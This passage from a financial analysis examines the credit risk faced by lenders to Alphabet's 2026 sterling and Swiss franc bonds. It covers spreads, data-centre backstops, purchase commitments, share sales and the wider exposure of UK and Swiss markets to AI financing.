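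Alphabet's market value is a broader measure of the lenders' safety, since shareholders lose money before lenders do. At the prices of its June share sale, Alphabet was worth about $4.3 trillion, more than 40 times its debt that month. If the shares lost 90% of their value, they would still be worth about four times that debt.

The spread shows how much default risk lenders were paid to take. A lender earns the same on average as from a gilt when:

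annual probability of default ≈ spread / (1 − share of the money recovered)

If lenders recover 40% after a default, a common assumption, the 45-basis-point spread on the three-year sterling bond compensates them for a default probability of 0.75% a year, or about 2.2% over three years. The 60-basis-point spread on the 2058 bond compensates them for a default probability of 1% a year, or about 27% over 32 years.

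Part of the spread pays lenders for holding a bond that is harder to sell than a gilt, and Alphabet's finances today are a poor guide to its finances in the 2050s. The spread may therefore be less generous than it looks for a company with Alphabet's rating.

### Promises that do not count as debt

Alphabet has also promised payments that are not counted in its debt. The table gives them in billions of dollars. The September figures come from Rijo and from Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

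| Promise | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases signed but not yet begun | 58.5 | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Data-centre backstops, signed | 16.9 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Further backstops, not yet signed | – | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Guarantees for power equipment | – | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Purchase commitments | – | 811.0 | 924.4 |

The June figure for purchase commitments is $707.0 billion excluding contracts with less than a year to run. The September figure may exclude them, in which case the commitments grew by 31% in three months instead of 14%.

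These amounts are not debts to add to the $101.1 billion. Alphabet will get computers, buildings and electricity for most of the money, and it may never have to pay anything under the guarantees.

In a backstop, Alphabet promises to pay the rent on a data centre if the tenant does not, much as a parent co-signs a student's lease. The promise lets a developer borrow more cheaply to build the data centre when lenders doubt that the tenant, a young AI company, will pay rent for ten years or more. If the tenant defaults, Alphabet can use the building itself or sublet it.

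The $48.0 billion is the most Alphabet could have to pay under the signed agreements, some of which last up to 15 years. If every tenant defaulted and Alphabet spread the payments over ten years, it would pay $4.8 billion a year, before any income from new tenants. Alphabet's operations brought in about $186 billion in the 12 months to June, so the backstops alone are very unlikely to bankrupt it.

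But tenants are most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when Alphabet would have trouble filling the buildings. It warns in its June filing that it could be left with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". In its accounts, Alphabet valued its obligation under the backstops at 0.4% of the maximum payment in December and 1.9% in June. It recorded only a small loss on them between those dates, so most of the increase probably came from new agreements.

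The purchase commitments matter more to lenders. A company that runs short of cash can normally cut its investment, but Alphabet has already promised to buy much of the equipment. In June, $200.7 billion of the commitments were short-term, more than the cash its operations had brought in over the previous year. Many of these purchases are already part of its spending plans, so the commitments mostly make those plans harder to cancel rather than adding to them.

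Alphabet expects to complete most of its supply contracts by 2030, though some energy contracts run until 2054. The three-year bonds therefore fall due while Alphabet is still paying for much of the equipment it has ordered. Lenders whose bonds mature in 2041 or 2058 will depend on whether that equipment earned a good return.

Alphabet's backlog, the revenue it expects from contracts customers have already signed, was $567.7 billion in September. That money would cover a large part of Alphabet's own commitments, but only if the customers can pay.

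One of those customers is Crux AI, a computing venture that Alphabet set up with the investment firm Blackstone. Crux accounts for $16.8 billion of the backlog. Alphabet owns a minority stake in Crux and has set aside $10.0 billion of its future backstops for it. If Crux failed, Alphabet could lose a customer and an investment, and have to pay for data centres.

The new leases may also lower the lenders' priority for repayment. Subsidiaries probably sign most of these leases, which gives the landlords a claim on those subsidiaries ahead of Alphabet's bondholders.

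### Why did the June share sales help lenders?

Alphabet never has to repay money it raises by selling ordinary shares. In June it raised $20.5 billion from a public sale and $10.0 billion from an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company.

Alphabet raised another $19.0 billion from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend of 6.25% and turn into ordinary shares in May 2029. The dividend comes to about $1.2 billion a year, but the company can pay it in new shares instead of cash. Owners of these shares rank behind the bondholders in a bankruptcy.

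In the third quarter Alphabet sold another $12.4 billion of shares, bringing the total to about $62 billion. That is 77 cents for every dollar of bonds it issued in the first nine months of the year. Without the share sales, it would have had to borrow more, spend its reserve or invest less.

The sterling bond terms don't require Alphabet to keep this money in the business. At the end of June, Alphabet still had board approval to buy back another $69.5 billion of its shares. It has paused buybacks, but if its investment slows, shareholders may want the cash, and lenders will have no say in whether they get it.

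### The risk of wider spreads

Lenders can lose money long before a default becomes likely. A wider spread lowers the price of existing bonds, just as a rise in government bond yields does.

In 2026, spreads widened on Alphabet's longest dollar bonds and its century bond. TwentyFour estimated that spreads for hyperscalers in general rose by around 30 basis points.

The table shows how much value five of the February bonds would lose from a rise of 30 basis points right after the sale. The last column gives that loss in months of interest.

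| Bond | Fall in price per 100 of face value | Months of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sterling, 2029 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Sterling, 2058 | 4.1 | 8 |
| Sterling, 2126 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Swiss francs, 2029 | 0.9 | 25 |
| Swiss francs, 2051 | 5.7 | 37 |

The low franc coupons again leave Swiss lenders with little income to absorb such a loss. The loss would be about £165 million on the whole sterling issue and about CHF 80 million on the whole franc issue. Spreads in the two markets may not move together, so the franc figures are illustrations, not estimates of what Swiss lenders lost.

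A lender who keeps the bond until Alphabet repays it gets the full amount back, so the loss is temporary. But a fund whose clients withdraw their money may have to sell at the lower price. Even a lender who waits misses the chance to buy Alphabet's debt later on better terms.

Alphabet had roughly $80 billion of bonds outstanding after the February sales. By the end of November its long-term debt was around $140 billion. The February lenders received nothing extra as the debt grew, because their coupons were fixed and the terms gave them no right to object.

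More borrowing makes default slightly more likely, which can widen spreads. An excess of bonds can also widen spreads even if the borrower is as safe as before. Investors who bought Alphabet's shorter bonds and can hold them to maturity have little reason to worry about wider spreads.

### Does borrowing in more countries spread the risk?

Alphabet spread $31.5 billion of debt across three currencies, which reduces the loss to any one group of lenders. If Alphabet defaulted and lenders recovered 40%, holders of the sterling bonds would lose £3.3 billion and holders of the franc bonds CHF 1.8 billion. The sterling loss would equal about 0.8% of the UK corporate bond market, which would be painful but is unlikely to threaten the British financial system on its own.

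Including Amazon's £4.25 billion sale, Alphabet and Amazon make up about 2.5% of the sterling market and around 3.5% of the main Swiss corporate index. These are noticeable shares for two borrowers that had no bonds in either market a year earlier, but a typical fund still holds mostly other companies' debt.

The case against this view is that many of these lenders were already exposed to AI through the stock market. If a hypothetical pension fund held £8 million in hyperscalers' shares and £500,000 in their sterling bonds, an AI downturn that halved the value of the shares and took 5% off the bonds would lose it £4 million on the shares and £25,000 on the bonds. The bonds would add only slightly to the fund's existing AI risk.

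An insurer that backs its annuities mainly with bonds may own few technology shares, so Alphabet's bonds could be its first large exposure to the technology industry. It can hold them through a fall in price, but a default or serious downgrade would hurt it as it would any other lender.

Selling bonds in more countries also makes it easier for Alphabet to borrow more in total. If it would otherwise have borrowed the same amount in dollars, the foreign sales only spread existing risk among more lenders, but they also create new risk if they let it build more data centres on credit. Both are probably partly true, since Alphabet could have raised the February money in dollars but might have struggled to raise the whole year's borrowing in dollars at the same price.

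The Bank of England is more worried about the links between AI borrowers and their lenders than about any single bond. Its *Financial Stability Report* of late November 2026 described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters, and warned that this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. The Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The European Central Bank warned in September that these companies could crowd out other borrowers.

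Alphabet's backstops show why such links are hard to see. A pension fund might own Alphabet's bonds and also lend to a data-centre developer whose tenant Alphabet has guaranteed. These are loans to two different companies, but both depend partly on Alphabet. The fund may not be able to find out how much, because Alphabet does not name the developers or tenants it covers, according to Sean.
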